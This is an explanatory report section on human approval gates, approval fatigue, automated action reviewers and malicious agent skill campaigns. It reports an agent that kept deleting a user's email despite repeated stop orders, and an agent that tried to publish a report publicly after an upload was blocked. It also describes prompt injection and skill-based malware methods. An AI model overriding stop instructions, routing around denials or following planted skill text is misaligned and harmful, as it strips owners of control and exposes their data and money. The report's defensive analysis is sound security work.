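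## Human approval for spending, sending and deleting

If a relay holds back four emails a month, an approval gate lets a person decide whether each one goes out. Software outside the model stops the action, shows it to the owner, and carries it out only if she approves. The model can't skip the gate, because the gate works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

Many owners rely on a much weaker safeguard, a line such as "ask me before you send anything" in the agent's instructions. The model usually complies, so the agent seems to require approval. But nothing blocks the action if the model overlooks the line or the line is dropped from the prompt.

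### The agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that she had told to wait for her approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had used it for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, where it suggested messages to archive or delete. She then gave it the same task on her real inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

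The real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the runtime replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue said that the size of her inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

The agent then ran shell commands to delete her mail. Willison (2026) reproduces her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. Her stop messages had the same weakness as her original instruction because both were text for the model to act on, so a reliable stop control has to end the process itself.

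The case rests on Yue's own account, and she wasn't certain of the cause. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wondered whether she had missed one. Reports disagree about the damage. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, say the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete them. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying the agent "deleted her entire inbox." The screenshot doesn't show which report is right, but a comment in one of the commands mentions moving old mail to the trash, so Yue may have been able to restore it.

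Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting, but that rule is another written request. When Wang, Tu and colleagues tested written safety rules, including one to confirm before acting, attacks still succeeded at an average rate of 59.9%. OpenClaw's approval check might have prevented the deletions, which ran as shell commands. The check covered such commands, at least in the version that Maloyan and Namiot examined two months later. If it had been set to ask every time, the first deletion would have required Yue's approval, regardless of what the summary had left out.

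### What an approval prompt has to show

An approval prompt does little good if the owner can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

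For a payment, the owner needs to see the payee, the amount and whether the charge repeats. "Pay 12 euros to the photo service?" is misleading if the service will charge 12 euros every month, or 144 euros a year. A fraudster can also put a familiar supplier's name above a new account number, so the prompt should flag any account the owner has never paid before.

Before approving an email, the user needs to see the full addresses of all recipients, including anyone copied in, and be able to open the attachments. Even then, she may miss a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. Because the recipient is correct and the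 file name is ordinary, the user can spot the problem only if she opens the file or the approval prompt shows where its contents came from.

These details have to come from the software that will carry out the action. If the model writes the description, a planted instruction can change the description along with the action.

Deletion is different because the owner can often make it reversible, in which case it may not need a prompt. The agent's software can move messages to the trash and files to a holding folder, and empty both only after a delay. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The delay needs to be longer than the gap between the owner's checks. If she looks at the trash once a week, a 24-hour delay will usually run out before she notices a mistake. She can also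 be harmed by missing a message while it is in the trash, such as a bank's warning that needs an answer by Friday.

### Invitations, forwarding rules and free trials

Some actions don't look like spending, sending or deleting but have the same effect. When an agent adds guests to a calendar event, the calendar service usually emails them an invitation. If the approval gate covers only the mail tool, a planted instruction could get the agent to put private text in the event's description and invite a stranger. The gate should treat an event with guests as an outgoing message, and allow events that nobody else will see, such as a dentist's appointment, without approval.

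Creating a forwarding rule only changes a setting and sends nothing, but the mail service then forwards every matching message, even when the agent is switched off. By approving one rule, the owner approves an unlimited number of emails she hasn't seen. Few people need an agent to create such rules, so the gate can simply block them.

If an agent needs human approval only for payments above 20 euros, it can sign up for a free trial without asking. If the service then charges 15 euros a month from the third week, each payment also stays under the limit. The rule has to require approval before the agent hands over card details, and the approval request should show the date and amount of the first charge.

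Sorting actions into these categories automatically is difficult. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a language model to classify tools by their consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. A tool can belong to several categories, and the strictest matching rule applies. In simulations of a rule that banned a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels across runs. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. It also reads only a tool's general description, not the details of each request, so it can't distinguish adding a dentist's appointment to a calendar from creating an event with a stranger on the guest list.

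### Approval while the owner is asleep

When a scheduled agent running at night reaches a step that needs approval, it can do everything up to that step and leave the step itself for later. It can save an email as a draft. For a payment or a deletion, the runtime can queue the exact request, then end the run or go on to other work. In the morning the owner reviews the queue, and ordinary software carries out the requests she approves.

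The approval queue has to preserve what the reviewer saw. Otherwise, the reviewer could approve a harmless message and the agent could change it before it is sent. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking with the reviewer again whenever the details of an action change after review. It is safer still for the software to store its own copy of the approved message and send that.

Queued requests should also expire. Suppose the agent queues a 90-euro invoice for payment on Monday, the owner pays it herself on Wednesday, and on Friday she forgets this and approves the queued request, paying the invoice twice. With a two-day limit, the request would have expired before Friday, and the agent would have needed to check again whether the invoice was still open.

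If the owner doesn't answer, the approval gate should block the action. Some programs instead go ahead unless she objects within a set time, such as an hour. That is reasonable for moving newsletters to the trash, because she can restore them, but it makes no sense for a payment at three in the morning, when she is probably asleep and won't see the request.

When someone denies an agent's request, the agent may look for another way to finish its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents do this by design. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website instead, but a separate check blocked it. If the mail tool requires approval, then the shell, the browser and anything else that can send data out need to require it too.

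### One approval for one exact action

Maloyan and Namiot propose an approval that covers one exact action and works only once, unlike a standing "Always allow" grant. Their gate checks where an action's inputs came from. If all of them came from sources the owner trusts, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the owner must approve it.

The gate identifies each action by a hash, a short code that in practice changes if any part of the data behind it changes. That data consists of the kind of action, its inputs, the exact details of the request, its target and the owner's device. The owner's approval contains this hash, an expiry time and a number that the gate accepts only once. If she approves an email to her accountant and the agent changes one letter of the address, the hash no longer matches and the gate holds the message. If the agent tries to send the approved email twice, the gate rejects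 the second attempt because the number has already been used. The approval arrives through a separate device that the model cannot write to.

In the example where an email became a scheduled job, the gate would trace the web address in the job back to the stranger's email and refuse to create the job without approval. The gate also denies any action whose inputs it can't trace. Approval given when a skill loads doesn't cover what the skill does later.

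This protection may require many approval prompts. The design treats everything that has entered the model's context during the session as an input to each later action, and a summary inherits the sources of whatever it summarises. Once the invented agent has read one email from a stranger, every payment, message or scheduled job in the rest of that session needs approval. The owner could reduce the prompts by marking regular suppliers as trusted, but a mail agent's main job is to handle messages from other people.

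Maloyan and Namiot haven't yet measured how well the design works or how much it inconveniences users. They wrote a reference version that passes 42 tests, and connected five of its ten checkpoints to a simulation of OpenClaw's scheduling. In that simulation, it blocked the stranger's job and admitted one based only on the owner's data. They also prove that the gate is sound under seven assumptions, including that every relevant read and write passes through a checkpoint. A skill that acts outside the checkpoints breaks that assumption, so they require a sandbox around the agent. Their planned experiments include attackers who adapt to the gate and 50 harmless tasks to measure inconvenience. They expect some owners to misread long approval screens, and hashes can't prevent that.

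### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most prompts are for safe commands that a careful user would also approve, so these rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. Rejection rates are better evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, but it also seems to get more attention.

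To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue might not explain the whole drop, because people who get through 50 prompts may be quicker to approve from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, but the refusal rate is so low that even a fair amount of bias would not change the conclusion that people miss most dangerous requests.

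Many users avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 damage reports, and some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may therefore have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's overall work, which isn't an option for the owner of an agent that works at night.

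The participants in Yan's study were more like the owner of a mail agent. None of the 113 worked in software, and they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Nearly all of them let the assistant call the airport, about a third let it buy a 25-dollar lounge pass, and a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They took about eight seconds to review each action. Eighteen prompts would hardly exhaust anyone, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Many of the extra actions looked helpful, and some participants may have wanted them.

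Another group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who had no rules. Yan can't say exactly why, since the groups' conditions differed in several ways, but an owner who sets every rule to "ask" still has to decide on each action when it comes up.

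Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the prompt showed:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
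| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests in the study were harmful. Real owners see far fewer harmful requests and have less reason to be suspicious, so they will probably miss a larger share.

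### Why 40 prompts can protect less than 3

Suppose the invented agent asks for approval 40 times a day. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the best prompt in that study, its owner would spend 22 minutes a day on approvals. With three prompts a day, she would spend less than two minutes. If she is willing to spend only two minutes a day, she can give each prompt three seconds when there are 40 of them, or 40 seconds when there are three.

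Now suppose that the agent attempts 20 harmful actions in a year. Fifteen of them are payments to new accounts, messages to new recipients or permanent deletions, and the three daily prompts cover only these. The other five are scattered among the routine actions. The catch rates below are invented, but the first is in the range that Anthropic measured:

| | Share she catches | Harmful actions covered | Stopped | Not stopped |
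|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts a day | 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 prompts a day | 60% | 15 | 9 | 11 |

With three prompts, the agent carries out five harmful actions without asking, but the owner is still better off as long as she catches more than two of the 15 harmful actions the prompts cover, or about 13%.

The advantage depends on choosing the right three. If they covered only three of the 20 harmful actions, she would stop about two, no more than with 40 prompts. She also shouldn't let the software choose them from her past clicks. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a preference, so a program that learns from them could remove the prompts she had stopped reading.

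### Signed payment mandates

The other parties to a payment may want proof that the owner approved it. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, points out that today's payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed and donated to the alliance, uses signed mandates instead of relying on that assumption.

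AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket. A payment mandate shows the companies that handle the money that the agent may pay for it. Suppose the owner is at her computer and wants two printer ink cartridges. The shop signs a checkout for them at 38 euros. A trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows her the checkout, and she approves both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of that checkout, so verification fails if the basket or the price changes afterwards.

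If she will be away, she instead signs open mandates that name the agent's own signing key and set limits, such as ink for no more than 40 euros by Friday. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates itself, and the shop and the payment companies check them against her limits. Each final mandate works once, and an open mandate can cover several purchases only if its limits on recurrence and total budget allow it.

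In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are strong evidence of which terms somebody signed and whether the purchase matched them. They don't show that the owner understood the terms or that the purchase was a good one. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, stress that the signatures don't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that shape a purchase before anyone signs. If a manipulated listing leads the agent to buy a single overpriced cartridge for 39 euros, every signature is valid and the purchase is within the limit. They catalogued 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated these on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine. For now, the invented agent will mostly deal with shops that take a card number and don't support mandates.

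### Do gates defeat the purpose of automation?

People use scheduled agents so that they don't have to attend to every email, but approving actions takes their attention again. An agent that stops for approval 40 times a day defeats that purpose. Waiting until morning for approval can also mean missing an opportunity. Google's example of a purchase made without a person present is limited-run tickets, which may sell out within minutes.

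Most of an agent's work doesn't need approval, though. The hypothetical agent can read, sort, search and draft all night, so nearly all the work is done before the owner spends two minutes on approvals in the morning. For the tickets, she can approve the event, maximum price and deadline in advance. The objection is strongest for an agent that answers many new customers, because each reply goes to someone unfamiliar. She could let it send a fixed acknowledgement and hold anything with free text or an attachment for approval, but those customers would wait longer for a full answer.

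### Automated reviewers

Another way to reduce interruptions is to have a second model review the agent's actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, and in October the company announced the same for most Claude apps. Some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A fast filter checks the rest, and a slower step reasons about anything flagged as possibly dangerous. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and withholds emails, web pages and other tool results because they may contain planted text.

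In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In the later study with 1,053 testers, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%.

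An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also tried 720 prompt-injection attacks on Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when those models ran without safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attacks had been optimised against an older model.

These figures come from coding, where a developer's recent messages show the reviewer what she wants now. The reviewer has less to work with when the agent is scheduled. The owner of a mail agent, for example, may have written her instructions a month ago. The reviewer also can't see where a detail came from. If the agent pays a supplier's new account, the reviewer sees an instruction to pay suppliers and a payment to a supplier, but not that the account number came from a stranger's email. A gate that checks the account number against the owner's own list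 of supplier accounts would catch this without using a model.

In Yan's study, a model reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions for a person to decide, and people approved 46% of them. Auto mode instead blocks an action its reviewer objects to and lets the agent try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user, and if nobody can answer, it ends the run. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions as a result.

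Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. An owner can similarly keep the three daily prompts and have an automated reviewer check the other 37 actions. If the reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions there too, it would stop about four of the five that the prompts don't cover. That would raise the number stopped in a year from 9 to about 13 out of 20.

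## Why installing a third-party skill is installing code

An approval gate lets an owner judge one payment or message at a time. Installing a skill is a much broader approval, because the author's instructions and programs will shape future runs. The invented agent has six third-party skills. None of their authors knows the owner's password, but each has some influence over an agent that reads her mail and can charge her card.

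### What a skill contains

A skill is usually a folder. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) describes Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced for Claude, as packages of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task needs them. Other agents have adopted the format, so a skill made for one can often run in another, which is convenient for honest authors and for attackers. According to Meller's *From magic to malware* (2026), a post for the password-manager company 1Password, a skill's folder centres on a text file named SKILL.md, and the specification sets no limits on what the author may write in it.

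Suppose the owner installs a harmless skill for filing invoices:

| Part | Contents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Files invoices that arrive by email" | The runtime adds it to the prompt, so that the model can tell when the skill is useful |
| Instructions | Save the attachment, name it after the supplier and date, and put it in that year's folder | The model reads them and calls the mail and drive tools |
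| Script | A short program that finds the date in a PDF | The computer runs it |
| Link | A web page about foreign date formats | The model may open it and read whatever the page contains that day |

Only the script looks like a program. But if the owner deleted it, the skill could still do most of what it does now, because the instructions alone lead the agent to open mail and write to the cloud drive. She also can't check the linked page just once, because its text may change.

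Longer skills often consist of several files that refer to one another, and the agent opens each file only when it needs it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* calls this progressive discovery. This approach keeps prompts short, but an owner who reads only the main file may miss important instructions in the others.

### How scripts and text take effect

Once a script starts, the computer runs it directly, like any other program, and the model may receive only the result. That is why the hidden scripts that Wang, Tu and colleagues tested worked even on a model that rejected nearly all harmful written instructions.

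*ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by the security company Koi, found several attacks of this kind on ClawHub. Two skills for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, contained working search code with one malicious line hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones. That line ran during a normal market search, contacted the attacker's server, and gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Another skill posed as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its keys, and sent the contents to an outside address.

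A skill's written instructions take effect when the model reads them and follows them with its own tools. Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that made money this way. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and money transfers. Its instructions had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always recommend those products through the publisher's referral links. The agent's owner received what looked like expert advice, while the publisher stood to earn commission and could change the products at any time. The other, letssendit, led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet ahead of a coin launch. The operator could buy at the lowest price before giving the agents their share, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for public demand.

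Attackers can also use a skill's text to get malware installed. Most of the malicious skills that Koi found had a "Prerequisites" section that listed another tool as required, with instructions for getting it. The tool was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, keys and browser sessions. The skill's own folder didn't have to contain any malware. Meller found the same method in a Twitter tool that was then the most downloaded skill on ClawHub. An agent that can run shell commands may follow the instructions itself. Otherwise, it may summarise them for its owner as the standard installation procedure, leading the owner to run the program.

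People write skills in Markdown, a simple text format, and Meller concludes that "Markdown is an installer". He also warns against relying on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools and can include consent checks. A skill can bypass those checks because its author can include shell instructions or a script instead of using MCP.

Text is a less reliable means of attack than a script, because a model may refuse to follow it. But a model is less likely to refuse an instruction that seems ordinary. An honest business might also write "always use the referral link", so a model has much less reason to reject it than "send the owner's passwords to this address". An owner should therefore read a skill's text as carefully as its scripts.

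### The case for calling it delegated authority

The claim that installing a skill is like installing code rests on three premises:

- A skill can cause the agent to act.
- Those actions use the agent's authority, such as its mail token or card.
- The skill's author is outside the owner's control.

If all of these premises hold, an owner who installs a skill delegates some of her authority to a stranger. The skill's author could misuse that authority, but the argument doesn't establish how likely this is. Most people who publish an invoice skill presumably want to help others file invoices.

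A sandbox limits what a skill's scripts can do. If the invoice skill's script runs in a container with one PDF, no network connection and no credentials, it can't read the mailbox, even if its author is malicious. But the model reads the skill's instructions outside that container and acts on them with the agent's usual tools. The script also returns a result to the model, which should be a date but could be an instruction to forward the invoice to a new address. To prevent this, the runtime would have to reject any result that isn't a date, much as the program between the reading and acting agents did for payments.

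It is less obvious that a text-only skill causes anything. Its words do nothing until a model follows them, and they can't make an agent that can only draft text transfer money. The agent can still give bad advice, as money-radar did. The owner installed the skill because she wanted the model to follow it, so she can't count on the model to treat its instructions with suspicion. If the skill is short, she could write the few lines she needs herself instead of relying on a third party.

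As a more general remedy, *ClawdPwned*, a research audit of ClawHub, proposes permission manifests, in which a skill lists the access it needs. Manifests work only if the runtime enforces them. With enforcement, a weather skill whose manifest lists only one weather service can't open the file containing the agent's keys. The owner still delegates some authority to the skill, but the amount is small and known.

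Enforcing permissions is easier for scripts than for text. The runtime can identify which script it started and refuse that script access to a file. When the model calls the mail tool, its decision may reflect the instructions of several skills at once, so the runtime can't reliably determine which skill's permissions should apply. One solution is to give the model only one skill at a time, with only that skill's tools, but jobs that combine several skills would then need separate sessions. A manifest also can't prevent a skill from misusing a permission it needs. For example, money-radar's manifest would have listed few permissions, since the skill only had to fetch a web page and answer questions.

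The premise about the author fails when the owner wrote the skill or her employer maintains it. A well-known outside author is probably safer than an anonymous one, but the owner has to be sure the skill really comes from that author. Attackers imitate names and take over real accounts, as one did with a developer's stolen GitHub token in the campaign reported last November.

Unit 42 goes further and says installation gives a skill "complete control over the agent's identity." That warning is reasonable for an OpenClaw agent whose skills share its prompt, tools and credentials, but too strong for an agent that can only read a calendar. The possible damage depends on what the agent can access and do, not on what the skill is for. The weather tool that Koi found needed no data more sensitive than a forecast, but it targeted the agent's keys.

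### The first wave on ClawHub

Attackers began publishing malicious skills within months of OpenClaw's release. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* dates 28 of them to 27–29 January 2026. In early February, Koi reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

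More than a hundred of the skills in the first count posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 57 as YouTube utilities. Another 17 claimed to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and Drive, which would have appealed to someone setting up an agent like the invented one. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the campaign focused on people who ran OpenClaw continuously, often on a dedicated computer such as a Mac mini.

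Other people who examined ClawHub in the same period reached very different totals:

| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| Bitdefender, as cited by Unit 42 | not given | not given | about 17% |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | not given | not given |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 "likely malicious" | 2,556 | 1.9% |

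The highest share is about nine times the lowest. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the registry was changing quickly and the auditors used different tests. Near-identical copies also have a large effect, since a count of listings depends partly on how often an attacker uploads. Koi's list includes 28 auto-updaters, most of which have the same name with a different random ending. Koi's 341 listings would form one large campaign and three small clusters if grouped by method.

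Even the smallest count includes skills that could badly hurt the owner of an agent that handles mail and payments. *ClawdPwned* describes one skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, and another that fills the agent's memory with text chosen by the attacker.

### Later campaigns

After the first wave, ClawHub began scanning published skills automatically. In June 2026, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that were still available at some point between February and May. They were money-radar, letssendit, two fake assistants for traders that delivered a Mac infostealer, and a skill whose author had padded a file to get past the scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 didn't state how many skills it had examined, so its report doesn't show how common malicious skills were.

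In August, Zenity Labs reported a larger campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills. The skills appeared on skills.sh three days later, still harmless. On 11 July, after people had begun installing them, the attacker changed a setup document in seven places. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that searched 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer for keys, tokens and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the setup document. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, on 2 August.

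In November, the company AIR Security described a campaign it named TrojanPony, which targeted Claude Code users. Since July, the attacker had published "improved" copies of popular skills. These copies worked like the originals but contained a hidden Windows program that downloaded tools for stealing credentials. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that one copy started the program during installation, while another started it each time the agent used the skill. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), skills.sh still listed one of the fakes on 26 November, with passing marks from three security scanners.

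AIR Security counted 487 affected repositories (project folders on GitHub). According to IT之家, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills, 51 were connected with a fake version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonged to real developers, and three were fake AI applications. Clubic reports that the 413 copies descend from only nine skills. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that the figure of 487 does not count infected computers or affected people.

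TrojanPony mostly reached coding assistants on Windows, while ClawHavoc targeted OpenClaw users and the Paperclip skills targeted developers' machines. Skills are therefore dangerous outside ClawHub too, although a script that searches for keys will find fewer in a vendor's cloud.

### From a listing to a victim

A malicious skill can do harm only after someone installs it and either its script runs or the model follows its text. None of the campaign reports includes a count of confirmed victims. Some give installation figures, but these are easy to misread.

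Zenity Labs reported 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family by adding up the registry's figures for all the skills in it. The registry counts every installation, including repeated ones by the same person. Several of the skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, as would be expected if most people installed the whole set at once. In that case, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and the number of people lower still. The early installations contained no malware, and later ones were dangerous mainly if the agent went on to set up Paperclip. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people were affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats this in the article, despite the reference to victims in its headline.

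A share of listings is also a poor guide to one owner's risk, because owners don't pick skills at random. If the invented agent's owner had picked her six skills at random from ClawHub in early February, the chance that at least one was malicious would have been 53% using Koi's share and 11% using the share in *ClawdPwned*. Her real risk was far lower if most malicious copies had few installations, but if she chose the most popular skill on the day Meller looked, she got malware. Snyk (2026), another security company, told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical security flaw. That seems to confuse the share of listings with the share of installations, and a skill with a security flaw isn't necessarily malicious.

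Actual installation counts for individual malicious skills are scarce. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of a fake version of ClawHub's own management tool, one of the few counts from the first wave. Popularity can be faked. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had a combined 2,482 stars, which AIR Security thinks the attacker very probably bought.

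Nearly everyone who published these counts sells protection against the problem. Koi's report ends by introducing its own skill scanner, and Snyk, Zenity, AIR Security and 1Password also sell security products. Koi and Unit 42 are less independent of each other than they appear, because Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's software among its products. These commercial interests are a reason to be careful with the percentages and headlines, but they give little reason to doubt that the malicious skills existed. Koi and Unit 42 published technical details that others can check, and the registries took down skills after receiving the reports.

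Removing a malicious skill from a registry doesn't remove it from users' computers, and uninstalling it doesn't always end the attack. Unit 42 found that some auto-updaters in the first wave also created a scheduled job that kept the attacker's connection alive after the owner deleted the skill. Such a job is easy to overlook on a computer that already runs scheduled jobs day and night.

### Skills compared with packages and browser extensions

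Programmers have long faced similar attacks through npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Koi's researchers had tracked attacks there and on browser extensions before they looked at ClawHub, and they recognised the method. Attackers choose a fast-growing registry where anyone can publish, imitate popular names, target users with something worth stealing, and hide the malicious part in something useful. Like a skill, a package may run a script during installation, and its author may add malware once people trust it.

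Unit 42 argues that skills are a different kind of threat, and its stronger reason is that they can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. Malware in a package would have to find a mail token and work out how to use it, while a skill's author can write "send this to the accountant" and leave the details to the model. Unit 42's other reason, that skills need no conventional exploit, is weaker because a malicious package doesn't need one either. It usually runs with all the permissions of the user who installed it. In the Paperclip campaign, the same attacker published packages on PyPI that stole the same kinds of credentials.

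Browser extensions are closer to skills in some ways, because they can also act inside the user's logged-in accounts. The browser asks the user to approve an extension's permissions and then enforces them, which most agents don't do for skills. Koi says agents have access to far more than a typical extension does. This is true for shell commands and local files, but an extension with permission to read every website can also read webmail.

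Researchers spotted the Paperclip attacker's first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within one hour, but the altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks and appeared on its list of trending skills. This comparison is rough because it covers only one attacker, and because the packages contained the infostealer itself while the skills contained only instructions for fetching it. Still, attackers may prefer skills if they stay up longer.

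### When the agent chooses the skill

People used to read setup instructions themselves, and might hesitate if a weather tool required them to run an unfamiliar program. An agent may carry out the instructions as part of its task, and may even find the skill itself. Koi wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent named Alex that regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. In its telling, the audit started when Alex asked its user what was in them.

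*AgentBaiting*, from another security company, Island, tested how agents find new skills and tools. Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all suggested repositories from a malware campaign, although nobody had given them a link. According to Island, an agent can treat the attacker's description as genuine documentation and pass the installation steps on to its user. Users may trust these steps more than a link from a stranger because they come from their own assistant.

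Package managers also install software automatically, and one package can bring in dozens of others that the programmer has never heard of. But a package manager follows a list that software can read and check, while an agent chooses what to install partly based on persuasive text. A malicious skill can also influence later choices. In the Paperclip campaign, the skills referred to one another, so a harmless-looking one could lead the agent to the setup document. They also described skills.sh as the authoritative source for skills and the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip.

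Suppose a scheduled agent receives a spreadsheet in an unfamiliar format overnight, searches for a skill that can open it, and installs the first plausible result. By morning, the stranger who wrote that skill has some influence over the owner's mail and card, and the owner has never seen the skill's name. She can prevent this by storing skills in a folder the agent can't write to and installing new ones herself from a separate account. If the agent can also run shell commands, she needs to limit those too, because it could otherwise download the same program without installing it as a skill.

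## How skills are reviewed and what review misses

Even an owner who installs every skill herself has to decide which ones to trust. ClawHub shows an audit result with each skill, and it is tempting to read a good result as "safe". But that word could be the answer to any of four questions:

| Question | What helps to answer it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the skill? | The account, its history and the source repository | Someone else may have taken over the account |
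| What do its files say? | Reading them, or scanning them with software | The skill may fetch more text or code later |
| What does it do when it runs? | A test run in isolation | The test may not trigger the harmful part |
| Is the installed version the one somebody reviewed? | Comparing the installed files with the reviewed ones | The review itself may have been poor |

A skill can be trustworthy in one respect but not in another. An honest author may publish a script with a serious mistake, and a reviewer may have carefully read version 1.2 when the owner is running version 1.3.

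### Who published it, and whether anyone else has looked

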